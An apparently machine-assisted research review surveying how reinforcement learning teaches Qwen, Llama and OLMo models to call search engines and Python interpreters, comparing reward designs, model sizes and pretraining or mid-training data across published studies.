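*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ran its main experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to put a query between two search tags whenever it lacked knowledge, and said it could search any number of times. The system then fetched three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, placed them in the response and let the model continue. If the model produced neither a search nor an answer, the system inserted a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and that the model should rethink. The model earned a reward only if its answer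 exactly matched the correct one.

The base model thus received the call format in the prompt and a reminder whenever it broke that format. The 7-billion-parameter base model made more valid searches as training went on, though Jin and colleagues show this as a curve and don't give a starting rate. For the first 100 steps, its responses mainly became shorter as it dropped filler text. It then began to search frequently, and its reward rose much faster. Instruction-tuned versions started higher and learned faster, but the base models reached similar training rewards by the end.

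Describing the format in a prompt doesn't always teach it fully. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added a reward for using the tags correctly. With PPO, the 3-billion-parameter base model's average score over seven question-answering sets rose from 30.3% to 38.9%, while the instruction-tuned version's rose only from 32.5% to 33.4%. The researchers attribute the base model's larger gain to base models being worse at following the instructions for calling the search engine, which leaves them more to learn from a format reward.

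The follow-up also compared two starting models, though both come from Qwen. One was Qwen2.5-7B, and the other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's solutions. The distilled model struggled to begin searching, so it had few successful searches to learn from. With PPO, it learned slowly and averaged 34.4%, against 43.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. With GRPO, its training collapsed, and it averaged 10.0%.

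Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller model's difficulty to weak instruction-following. It was slow to learn search even though it descends from the Qwen model with the strongest known code habit, so a prior for one tool evidently doesn't carry over to another. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model, which DeepSeek built from general-purpose Qwen2.5, did learn to search with both algorithms. But it is also twice as large, so we can't tell from this comparison whether specialised mathematical training caused the smaller model's difficulty.

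Another test shows that these models don't search merely because the prompt mentions it. When Jin and colleagues replaced the search results with random passages, Qwen2.5-7B quickly stopped searching. With BM25, a weaker search engine that matches keywords, the model searched more and more often, apparently to make up for poor results. The answer reward could therefore lower the search rate when the tool was useless and raise it when repeated calls helped.

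### Does Llama search without a separate reward for it?

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen2.5-7B base model with nearly the same recipe. The prompt supplied special tags for queries, and training had two stages:

1. On 350 questions, the model earned 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for following the format. The correctness of the answer didn't matter.
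2. On 8,148 questions, the model earned a score between 0 and 1 for how well the words of its answer matched the correct answer, and lost 2 if it broke the format. It earned nothing for searching.

When Song and colleagues left out the first stage, Llama answered every question without using the search engine. They don't report the same test for Qwen, so this isn't evidence that Qwen would have started searching by itself. The Llama model was also instruction-tuned, and its preference for answering directly may come from that tuning rather than from its pretraining.

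The penalty offers a possible explanation. Suppose that searching raises the expected answer score by $\Delta$ but makes the model break the format with probability $q$. Compared with answering directly in the correct format, the change in expected reward is

$$\Delta - 2q$$

If searching raises the answer score by 0.3, it increases the total reward only when the model breaks the format in fewer than 15% of its attempts. A model that breaks the format more often would get a higher reward by not searching, even if the results were useful. The first stage avoids this problem by teaching the format before the penalty applies. However, Song and colleagues changed their format rules several times during development and don't say which version they were using when Llama stopped searching.

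With both stages, Llama and Qwen scored similarly. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, GPT-4o-mini judged 74.6% of Llama's answers correct and 75.0% of Qwen's. Qwen led by at most 3.2 points on the other three sets, and the scores were equal on one of them. Song and colleagues think that Qwen learned to break questions down better. Asked who was US president in the year Citibank was founded, Qwen searched for the founding year and then for the president in 1812. Llama first put the whole question into one query, learned the year from the results, and then searched again. Both found James Madison. The example is one transcript from each model, and the two differ only in how the models searched.

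Reinforcement learning also improved on imitation by a similar amount in both families. Song and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 4,768 worked solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most of which included searches. Reinforcement learning outscored this fine-tuning by 10.5 points for Qwen and 10.0 for Llama, averaged over three of the sets.

Llama's refusal to search may be specific to this recipe. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports results for the Search-R1 method on two instruction-tuned models of the same size. Each also went through reinforcement learning without a search engine. Average exact-match scores over seven question-answering sets were:

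| Model | Trained without search | Trained with Search-R1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6% | 40.7% | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 23.1% | 38.1% | 15.0 |

Llama almost certainly used the search engine to gain its 11 points. On PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure subjects, its score rose from 23.1% to 44.8%. Both Search-R1 models score close to zero out of 100 on *AdaSearch*'s measure of how well a model decides whether a question needs a search. That would fit models that search almost every time, even on questions they could answer unaided.

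In its original form, Search-R1 gave no separate reward for searching and no penalty for a broken format. If *AdaSearch* kept those settings, an instruction-tuned Llama can learn to search from an answer reward and a prompt. The Llama model in *AdaSearch* was smaller and slightly newer than the one in *R1-Searcher*, and the prompt also differed, so comparing the two papers doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

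### What about base models?

These comparisons leave the effect of pretraining uncertain because the models also differ in instruction tuning. *R1-Searcher* and *Mirage or Method?* each compare an instruction-tuned Llama with a base Qwen. *AdaSearch* compares two instruction-tuned models, which is fairer, but Meta and Alibaba tuned them on different data. A controlled test would start from base models of both families and use the same prompt, reward and algorithm.

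*ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains with simulated search results instead of a real engine, comes closer. It includes a run that starts from the Llama-3.2-3B base model. That run was meant to study whether training should exclude the tokens of retrieved documents, and its published curve tracks reward. The curve doesn't show how often the model searched at the start or how much that changed, since reward can also rise when direct answers improve.

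It is also unclear how much starting from an instruction-tuned model helps. *ReSearch* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to search, without first fine-tuning them on examples, and the instruction-tuned versions scored higher than the base models on every benchmark. In *Search-R1*, the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with PPO (43.1% to 38.5%), while the instruction-tuned version scored higher with GRPO (39.6% to 35.0%). Both gaps are 4.6 points, which is as large as most of the differences between Llama and Qwen described above.

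The evidence for interpreters is narrower still. ToRL and the later experiments by Bai and colleagues trained only Qwen models, so their rising code rates can't be compared with those of Llama or OLMo models trained the same way. The Llama models' code rates of zero come from experiments that provided no interpreter and didn't mention one in the prompt. Llama's success with search suggests that a prompt can supply a call format that a model wouldn't use unprompted, but none of these studies gave Llama a working interpreter to test whether the same holds for Python.

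All of these comparisons use base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. They don't show how newer base models compare, and neither do the experiments on newer models described earlier.

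## Does model size change which strategy appears?

In Shao and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and the one with 1.5 billion wrote none. The smaller model solved so few problems that this comparison is weak, but it suggests that size may matter as well as family. A larger model may retain more of the code-based solutions in its pretraining data, or write programs that run more often, and either would make tool use more common. It may also need programs less because it can already do the calculation in prose, which would make tool use less common. These effects can cancel out, so a code rate alone doesn't show which of them are present.

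### Qwen2.5 at three sizes

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (Mai, Xu et al., 2025) trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to use Python. Its method, ZeroTIR, has no cold start and rewards only the final answer. As in ToRL, the system executes the model's programs during the response, up to a call limit that differs between runs.

No single setting covers all three sizes, but five pairs of runs differ only in size. The averages below cover seven sets of competition problems. (They come from the individual scores, because two of the printed averages for the 7-billion-parameter model are about a point too high.)

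| Algorithm and training data | Call limit in training / testing | Smaller model: accuracy, code ratio | Larger model: accuracy, code ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ORZ-57k | 20 / 20 | 1.5B: 17.2%, 4.09 | 7B: 31.0%, 3.49 |
| Reinforce++, DeepMath | 2 / 2 | 7B: 28.3%, 1.71 | 32B: 34.2%, 1.69 |
| Reinforce++, DeepMath | 2 / 4 | 7B: 29.1%, 2.42 | 32B: 35.7%, 1.99 |
| Reinforce++, DeepMath | 4 / 2 | 7B: 31.0%, 2.26 | 32B: 39.3%, 1.56 |
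| Reinforce++, DeepMath | 4 / 4 | 7B: 31.1%, 2.47 | 32B: 38.3%, 1.86 |

The code ratio may count every program in a response, whether or not the program ran. It is not the share of responses with code, because it exceeds 1. The 7-billion-parameter model with a ratio of 3.49, for example, wrote code in 89% of its responses. The ratio can't be the number of executed calls per response either, because it reaches 3.69 in a run that allowed only two.

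The larger model was more accurate and had a lower code ratio in every pair, though in one pair the ratios were nearly equal. Comparing the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion-parameter one would be misleading because their algorithms, training problems and call limits also differ. Changing only the training problems can have a larger effect than changing model size. With Reinforce++ and a limit of two calls, switching the 7-billion-parameter model from ORZ-57k to DeepMath reduced its code ratio from 3.69 to 1.71.

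Even the matched pairs don't isolate size completely. Mai and colleagues removed problems if fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the model's sampled answers were correct. Models of different sizes solve different problems, so the two models in each pair also learned from different selections of the same data.

The scaling "law" that Mai and colleagues describe is a set of trends. Accuracy, response length and code use generally rise during training, and accuracy also rises with model size and the call limit. A scaling law in machine learning is usually a fitted equation that predicts, for example, how a model's error falls as its size or training compute grows. Mai and colleagues fit no such equation and leave the mathematical form to future work.

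### How much does the interpreter help at each size?

With PPO and ORZ-57k, the interpreter raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 10.6% to 17.2%. At 7 billion parameters, ZeroTIR averaged 31.0%, compared with 18.9% for a model another team had trained on the same problems without a tool. At 32 billion parameters, the corresponding text-only model averaged 35.9%, and the four ZeroTIR runs ranged from 34.2% to 39.3%. The benefit seems to shrink at the largest size, although the algorithm and training problems also differ in the 32-billion-parameter comparison.

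The interpreter helped least on the easier problems. On MATH-500, it raised the smallest model's score from 55.8% to 62.6%, but the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models scored slightly below their text-only counterparts.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, found a similar pattern with a different method. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50.5% on AIME 2024, against 22.1% for text-only training. At 32 billion parameters, it scored 59.9%, against 50.0% for another team's text-only model. The lead from tool use fell from 28 points to 10, which fits the idea that larger models need the tool less on a fixed set of problems. On harder problems, the larger model might need it just as much.

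ToRL shows no such decline between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues report that the interpreter added up to 12 points on AIME 2024 at the smaller size and 14 at the larger. But ToRL started from Qwen2.5-Math, which seems to have helped the small model most. Averaged over the two AIME sets and MATH-500, ToRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 43.7% and ZeroTIR's scored 29.7%. At 7 billion parameters, ToRL scored 51.8% and ZeroTIR 52.3%. The recipes also differ in other ways, but extra mathematical training may partly make up for small size.

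Random rewards also took longer to help the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model than the larger one. The smaller model still benefited from code, since forcing both models to begin with Python improved the smaller one more.

### The early dip in code use

In ZeroTIR, code use consistently dipped at the start of training before increasing. Mai and colleagues suggest that the models' early programs were poor, so responses with several calls earned little reward, and training moved the models towards a single effective call. More than 90% of the correct responses with code used just one call, even when more were available.

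GRPO's arithmetic would predict the dip for a model that initially does worse with code, and the same reasoning applies to the algorithms used here. Whether the model recovers depends on whether it still writes enough successful programs during the dip for the reward to reinforce. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run with a limit of two calls, the code ratio ended at 0.07 and accuracy was no better than without a tool. With a limit of four, the ratio ended at 2.16 and accuracy was 6 points higher. A limit of two should have been enough if one call usually suffices, so the difference may come partly from chance early in training. These are single runs, and repeats with other random seeds would show how often a model of this size abandons the tool.

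### A small model that learned to answer without the tool

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a clearer case. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with ReTool, a method that normally begins with a cold start on solutions containing code. The prompt required the model to run Python at least once before answering. Training accuracy rose, but the model increasingly answered without running Python.

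Over the first 100 steps, only 1.49% of the model's 25,600 rollouts used the interpreter, and 73 of the steps had no calls. Each step has 256 rollouts, so the roughly 380 rollouts with calls would fill only one and a half steps. The rate of tool use must therefore have been low from the start or fallen almost at once.

About 28% of the rollouts with a tool call were correct, compared with 49% of those without one, so the reward would have favoured direct answers. The final model averaged 28.6% over six benchmarks, nearly the same as the 28.3% of a model trained without tools.

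The researchers trace this kind of decline to the way the final reward is shared out. Suppose that correct and incorrect responses contain equally many turns, where a turn is a stretch of model-written text between tool outputs, and have advantages of +1 and −1. If correct responses average 50 tool-call tokens per turn and incorrect ones 80, the calls receive a net negative push even though some of them helped. For the version of GRPO in the study, the total credit for tool-call tokens is

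$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $N$ the number of generated tokens and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward across turns. The averages $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect responses. Failed programs make the imbalance worse because the model tends to try again. At the end of one run, it made another call 89.4% of the time after its first program failed, but only 11.9% of the time after it succeeded.

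That run used the 3-billion-parameter model, which kept calling the tool even though the tool-call credit was negative in about four fifths of the batches. The tool-use rate was 68% over the first 200 steps and 72% over the next 300. But the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%, and accuracy peaked at 39.0% before dropping to 26.6%, below the 35% of a model trained without tools. So negative credit can damage tool use without eliminating it. This run also used a different algorithm and different problems from the ReTool run, so size may not explain why the model kept calling the tool.

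*When Credit Turns Against Tools* does not report tool-use rates for ReTool at 3 or 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter ReTool model averaged 36.8%, compared with 36.4% without tools, so it may also have mostly answered directly. But on AIME 2025 it scored 6.6%, compared with 2.3% without tools, so it may have kept using the interpreter on some hard problems.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept using tools when trained with a different algorithm, the researchers' own TACA. This method offsets the negative credit on calls, compares rewards with and without the tool, and retrains the model on successful calls. With TACA, the model called the tool in 75.8% of rollouts over the same 100 steps, with about the same training accuracy as ReTool and a benchmark average of 33.2%. A small model can therefore learn to use the interpreter, though its size may make the outcome more sensitive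 to the training method.

An even smaller model from another family also called tools often. In the study, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged 3.4 turns in correct responses on MATH, compared with 1.9, 2.4 and 1.6 for the Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Llama did use a working interpreter here, but the model was already instruction-tuned and the prompt required Python.

### Better programs or less need for them?

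Before reinforcement learning, small models often do much worse when given an interpreter. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* and Xue and colleagues each tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 with and without one:

| Model, before reinforcement learning | Test | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Average of six benchmarks | 21.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Average of six benchmarks | 31.6% | 20.2% |
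| Qwen2.5-7B base | MATH-500 | 51.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | MATH-500 | 43.1% | 37.0% |

Within each pair, the larger model keeps much more of its accuracy with the tool. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 4.2% to 7.1%. Larger models therefore start with more successful tool use for the reward to reinforce. However, these figures measure only accuracy, and a model whose programs run can still lose accuracy by misreading the output or failing to finish.

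Results with other tools give some support to the idea that larger models make more reliable calls. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) trained models to find relevant code in software repositories. Its 7-billion-parameter model had a lower success rate at first and took more turns as training went on, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models made fewer, more precise calls. In *WebSeer* (2025), reinforcement learning after fine-tuning steadily improved a 14-billion-parameter search agent but did little for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter ones, which repeated text and wrote malformed calls.

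Unreliable code can't be the whole explanation, though. In the ReTool run where the model nearly stopped using Python, 79% of the few calls it made still ran successfully, but responses containing those calls were less likely to end in a correct answer.

The number of tool calls a model makes is also a poor measure of how many it needs. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) applied the ReTool recipe, including the cold start, to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. All three made more calls as training went on, and the increase was fastest in the smallest model. Averaged over three benchmarks, the trained 7-billion-parameter model made 5.1 calls per problem and the 32-billion-parameter model made under 3. Adding a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers cut both averages by more than 60% with little change in accuracy, so many of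 the calls had been unnecessary.

The published ReTool models show the opposite pattern. On easy school-level problems, Zeng and colleagues counted 3.09 tool calls per problem for the 32-billion-parameter version and 1.19 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Size doesn't reliably predict how often a trained model calls a tool, even when the training methods share a name.

More capable models do not always benefit less from tools. *Toolformer* (2023) taught models to call tools without reinforcement learning, and the tools began to help only at about 775 million parameters. Larger models performed better both with and without tools, but the gap between the two remained large even at the biggest size.

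There is less evidence that larger models retain more code from pretraining. A direct test would take models of different sizes pretrained on the same data, give them the same prompt, and compare how often they write code before any reinforcement learning. Retaining more from pretraining might not lead to more code, since in one controlled pretraining experiment the answer format that reinforcement learning favoured changed with model size.

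### Larger and newer models

These comparisons under reinforcement learning stop at 32 billion parameters. For larger systems, there are tool-call counts from finished models, including two with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. On easy problems, Zeng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.98 calls per problem and GLM-4.6 made 0.09. Both had already been post-trained, so the roughly elevenfold difference could come from their training rather than their size. Size is also ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, because it has many more parameters in total than are active for any one token.

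Among newer models, larger ones can also be less likely to discover a tool. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested Claude and Qwen3.5 models on a game about opening locked doors. A model can search for the keys one at a time or combine two parts into a machine that supplies them. Larger models generally won more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5-27B less often than Qwen3.5-4B. The larger models collected the necessary parts at least as readily, but were less likely to combine them. The experiment involved no further training, so it remains unclear whether rewarding correct answers would strengthen or reverse this tendency in a Qwen3.5 base model.

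## Which earlier training stage puts the strategy there?

Comparing finished base models shows that their habits differ, but not where the habits came from. To find the source, researchers have to choose the training data themselves or test one model at many points in its training.

Experiments of both kinds suggest that any stage before reinforcement learning can give a model a habit that the reward then amplifies. For code, the best evidence concerns pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of code and prose solutions, then counted how often each format appeared during reinforcement learning. The other experiments below measured accuracy or habits of reasoning in prose, and none returned a tool's output to the model while it was working on a problem. Fine-tuning can also give a model the habit of writing code,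 as it did for OLMo2-7B-SFT.

### Small models trained on known mixtures

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Nearly every mixture contained two collections of mathematical documents, FineMath-3+ and Algebraic-Stack. The researchers then added question-answer pairs from up to three public datasets, as plain text without a chat template:

| Dataset | Pairs | Form of the solutions | Model that wrote them |
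|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Prose | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct |

The function in TinyGSM always has the same name, and OpenMathInstruct1 uses distinctive tags, so a simple text search shows which dataset a response imitates. Responses with neither marker counted as prose.

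The sample solution from OpenMathInstruct1 opens with "Let's solve this problem using Python code". Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math begin its answers with almost the same sentence to raise its accuracy. Public mathematics data therefore contains such openings, though this doesn't show that Qwen trained on this dataset.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers mostly used PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and rewarded only correct answers. When a response contained a program in either code format, the grader ran it and took the result as the answer. This setup falls between executed tool use and code reasoning. An interpreter did the arithmetic, which favours code, but the grader never returned the output to the model, so the model couldn't respond to an error.

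The 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets first answered in a mixture of formats. Within the first pass through the training questions, it switched almost entirely to writing TinyGSM programs, and its accuracy rose fastest during this period. The accuracy of its most common answer out of 64 rose by about 5%, but pass@64 fell slightly by the end. The model became more reliable without solving a wider range of problems, as one would expect from elicitation.

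Training also made the format more consistent even in a model pretrained only on TinyGSM, which had no other dataset to move away from. The model increasingly copied the question into its function's docstring, as TinyGSM solutions do. It also settled on one style of quotation mark, though that choice can't affect whether a program gives the right answer. GRPO produced nearly the same trends, which is consistent with its giving every token in a successful rollout equal credit.

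### How the mixture and the size of the model changed the result

The format that took over was not always the same:

| Parameters | Question-answer data in pretraining | Format after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three datasets | TinyGSM code |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and 4 passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code |
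| 150 million | TinyGSM and 8 passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| 1 billion | All three datasets | Prose |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | Prose |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM and 4 passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

Reinforcement learning can make a less common format take over. When pretraining included four passes of OpenMathInstruct1, the smaller model began reinforcement learning with 62% of its answers in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it switched to TinyGSM's within the first pass of reinforcement learning. At a starting share of 28%, about 93% of sets of eight responses would contain at least one TinyGSM program, so training would have many examples it could reinforce. In most of the runs with small models, the format with the highest accuracy after pretraining took over. Qwen2.5-7B's move from code to prose followed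 the same pattern.

Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 reversed the outcome. The model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but it ended up writing almost only OpenMathInstruct1 code. Its accuracy was lower than in the run with four passes and fell further near the end. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning. They got the same two outcomes with GRPO, so a fluke in one PPO run is unlikely, although both algorithms started from the same two pretrained models.

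The outcome is hard to predict from a base model's code rate. Two models with similar first answers went in opposite directions because their pretraining data differed. The number of examples doesn't determine the starting rate either. The model imitated OpenMathInstruct1 more than twice as often as TinyGSM, even though four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 amount to 7.2 million examples, compared with TinyGSM's 12.3 million.

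The larger model trained on all three datasets switched to prose, although prose was its least common format at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM programs. Neither frequency nor accuracy would therefore have predicted the switch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, its prose answers may have improved faster than its programs once training began. When the mixture contained only code solutions, the larger model kept using code but settled on a different format from the smaller model.

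The training method affected how completely one format took over. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was ten times larger, the model still gave some answers in prose and was about as accurate. Expert iteration samples 64 answers per problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the original model on them. It shifted the formats only mildly and was less effective than PPO. Starting from a model pretrained on eight passes of TinyGSM, PPO reached almost 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%.

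Pretraining data affected accuracy much more than reinforcement learning did. The billion-parameter model with only TinyGSM in its question-answer data scored 4.8% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning on GSM8K and 9.6% after. With OpenMathInstruct2 added to its pretraining, it scored 33.4% before and 43.6% after. OpenMathInstruct2 contains synthetic problems resembling those in MATH, which probably explains much of the difference. The highest score, 44.4%, came from a model given OpenMathInstruct2 and another question set but neither of the two code datasets, so code solutions were not necessary to reach it.

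These experiments show that the content of pretraining can determine which kind of code a model later writes. But all the data went into a single stage of training, so the experiments can't show whether the same data would have more effect if it came later.

### Giving Llama a habit just before reinforcement learning

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested late additions directly. They started from a difference between two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number puzzle Countdown. For example, a player given the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

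Both models started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to rise. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' responses:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
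- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size and still rarely backtracked, so greater size did not make up for whatever Qwen had learned from its data.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these behaviours caused the difference by fine-tuning the models on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before reinforcement learning. This is a cold start, which they call priming. Llama improved as much as Qwen or more when the solutions included backtracking. It stayed at around 30% to 35% when they contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, so longer responses alone weren't enough.

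In another version, all of Claude's solutions reached a wrong answer but still showed the four behaviours. Llama did just as well after this priming as after priming with correct solutions, so the examples can't have helped mainly by teaching it right answers. They gave it a way of working, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the parts that led to reward. After priming with all four behaviours, training increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two.

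Priming on Countdown solutions might help only with Countdown, so the researchers also tried more general data. They used Qwen2.5-32B to search OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents with and without the four behaviours. The same model then rewrote each document as a question, a train of thought and an answer, producing two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each. After next-token training on the set rich in the behaviours, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, but after training on the other set it improved little.

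This extra stage counts as mid-training under the definition used here, although Ai2's largest Olmicro model had about 12,000 times as many mid-training tokens. Evidently, a small amount of well-chosen text can change what reinforcement learning achieves.

Qwen2.5-32B rewrote the documents in both sets, so its general writing style can't explain the difference between them. For the behaviour-rich set, however, the researchers instructed Qwen to include the behaviours. Some of them may therefore have come from Qwen and not from the original web pages, which complicates the conclusion.

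These experiments show that Llama could acquire the behaviours late, but not when Qwen acquired them. They also measured only reasoning in prose and accuracy on one puzzle, so it remains to be tested whether 8.3 million tokens containing programs would give Llama a comparable habit of writing code.

### Does the timing of the data matter?

*OctoThinker* (2025) describes a larger attempt to make Llama a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Its mid-training has two stages. In the first, the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's parameters, stays steady while the model improves at mathematics. In the second, the learning rate falls, and copies of the model train on different mixtures of data, producing models that behave differently.

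The copies are identical until they split, so differences between them must come from the final mixture or from chance. Comparing Qwen with Llama can't isolate the cause in this way. *OctoThinker* introduces the distinctive data late on the grounds that a falling learning rate amplifies its effect. If so, a developer could shape a model's habits with a fairly short stage, and the number of code examples in a model's whole training history could be a poor guide to how much code it writes.

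*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, compares the stages in a controlled setting. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training. Both approaches used the same total amount of computation, so the gain didn't come from training for longer.

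Pretraining still mattered in this setting, because the models could carry their reasoning over to rare contexts only if pretraining had included some examples of them, though a small amount was enough. Like *OctoThinker*, the study is about reasoning, so it doesn't show how many examples of tool use a model would need.

### Following OLMo 2 through its own training

*Probe with Participation Trophies* takes the other approach and follows one model over time. Ai2 released OLMo 2 with checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The researchers ran reinforcement learning separately from 37 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training. They used arithmetic word problems generated from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each run lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote four responses to one problem.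 For each checkpoint, they did four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards.

They describe three phases, which three of the checkpoints illustrate:

| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain with correct rewards | Mean gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pretraining | 0.5% | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
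| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 points | +26.8 points |

Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards help. Later, correct rewards become effective. Once mid-training begins, random rewards sometimes produce large gains too. The researchers call these three phases dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

The change at the start of mid-training came after only 5 billion tokens, about 0.13% of what the model had already seen. OLMo 2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training problems and a dataset derived from TinyGSM, so the model had just trained on problems much like those in the test. The learning-rate schedule changed at the same time, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the new data. This matters if *OctoThinker* is right about falling learning rates.

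### Reachability

A model's score before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to its score afterward. OLMo 2 scored 3.5% after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining. After reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the four runs from the earlier checkpoint averaged 5.3%, and those from the later one averaged 31.1%.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* uses the term *reachability* for how far a model can improve from its current state under stated limits on training. For a checkpoint with parameters $\theta_0$ and a training budget $B$, the definition is

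$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of permitted training procedures, $\mathcal{A}$ is one of them, $U$ is the randomness in a run, and $J$ is the score on the task. The whole expression is the best average score any permitted procedure can achieve within the budget.

The researchers then restrict $\mathfrak{A}$ to procedures that never use information about which answers are correct. Random-reward training is one of these, so its average gain gives a lower bound on what they could achieve, which is why the researchers use random rewards as a measuring tool. A correct reward might teach the model something new, whereas an improvement under random rewards has to come from the model itself and the problems it receives.

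For tool use, the corresponding quantity would be how often a model could come to call a tool within a given amount of training, whereas the prior describes only what the base model does before that training. In *Echo Chamber*, two models started with similar formats and then diverged, which shows why both quantities matter.

### Identical rollouts, different results

When two checkpoints respond differently to reinforcement learning, one possible reason is that they generate different rollouts. The better model may simply produce better examples to learn from. To rule this out, the researchers took the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and trained both on exactly the same responses with the same random rewards. They did this once with responses written by the earlier checkpoint and once with responses written by the later one, repeating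 each combination 16 times:

| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean change | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

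The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of rollouts. The rollouts were the same and these updates didn't use clipping, so neither better rollouts nor clipping can explain the difference. Something in the model's parameters had changed how it responded to training.

The result is less solid than it looks, because the 80.0% comes from a single run. The next best run in its group reached 44.0%, and the median run finished at 11.5%, slightly below where it started. Of six planned statistical tests, only one was significant after correction for the number of tests. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint changed more, up or down, than the earlier checkpoint when both learned from the earlier checkpoint's responses. The evidence that the mid-training checkpoint changes more is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reliably improves.

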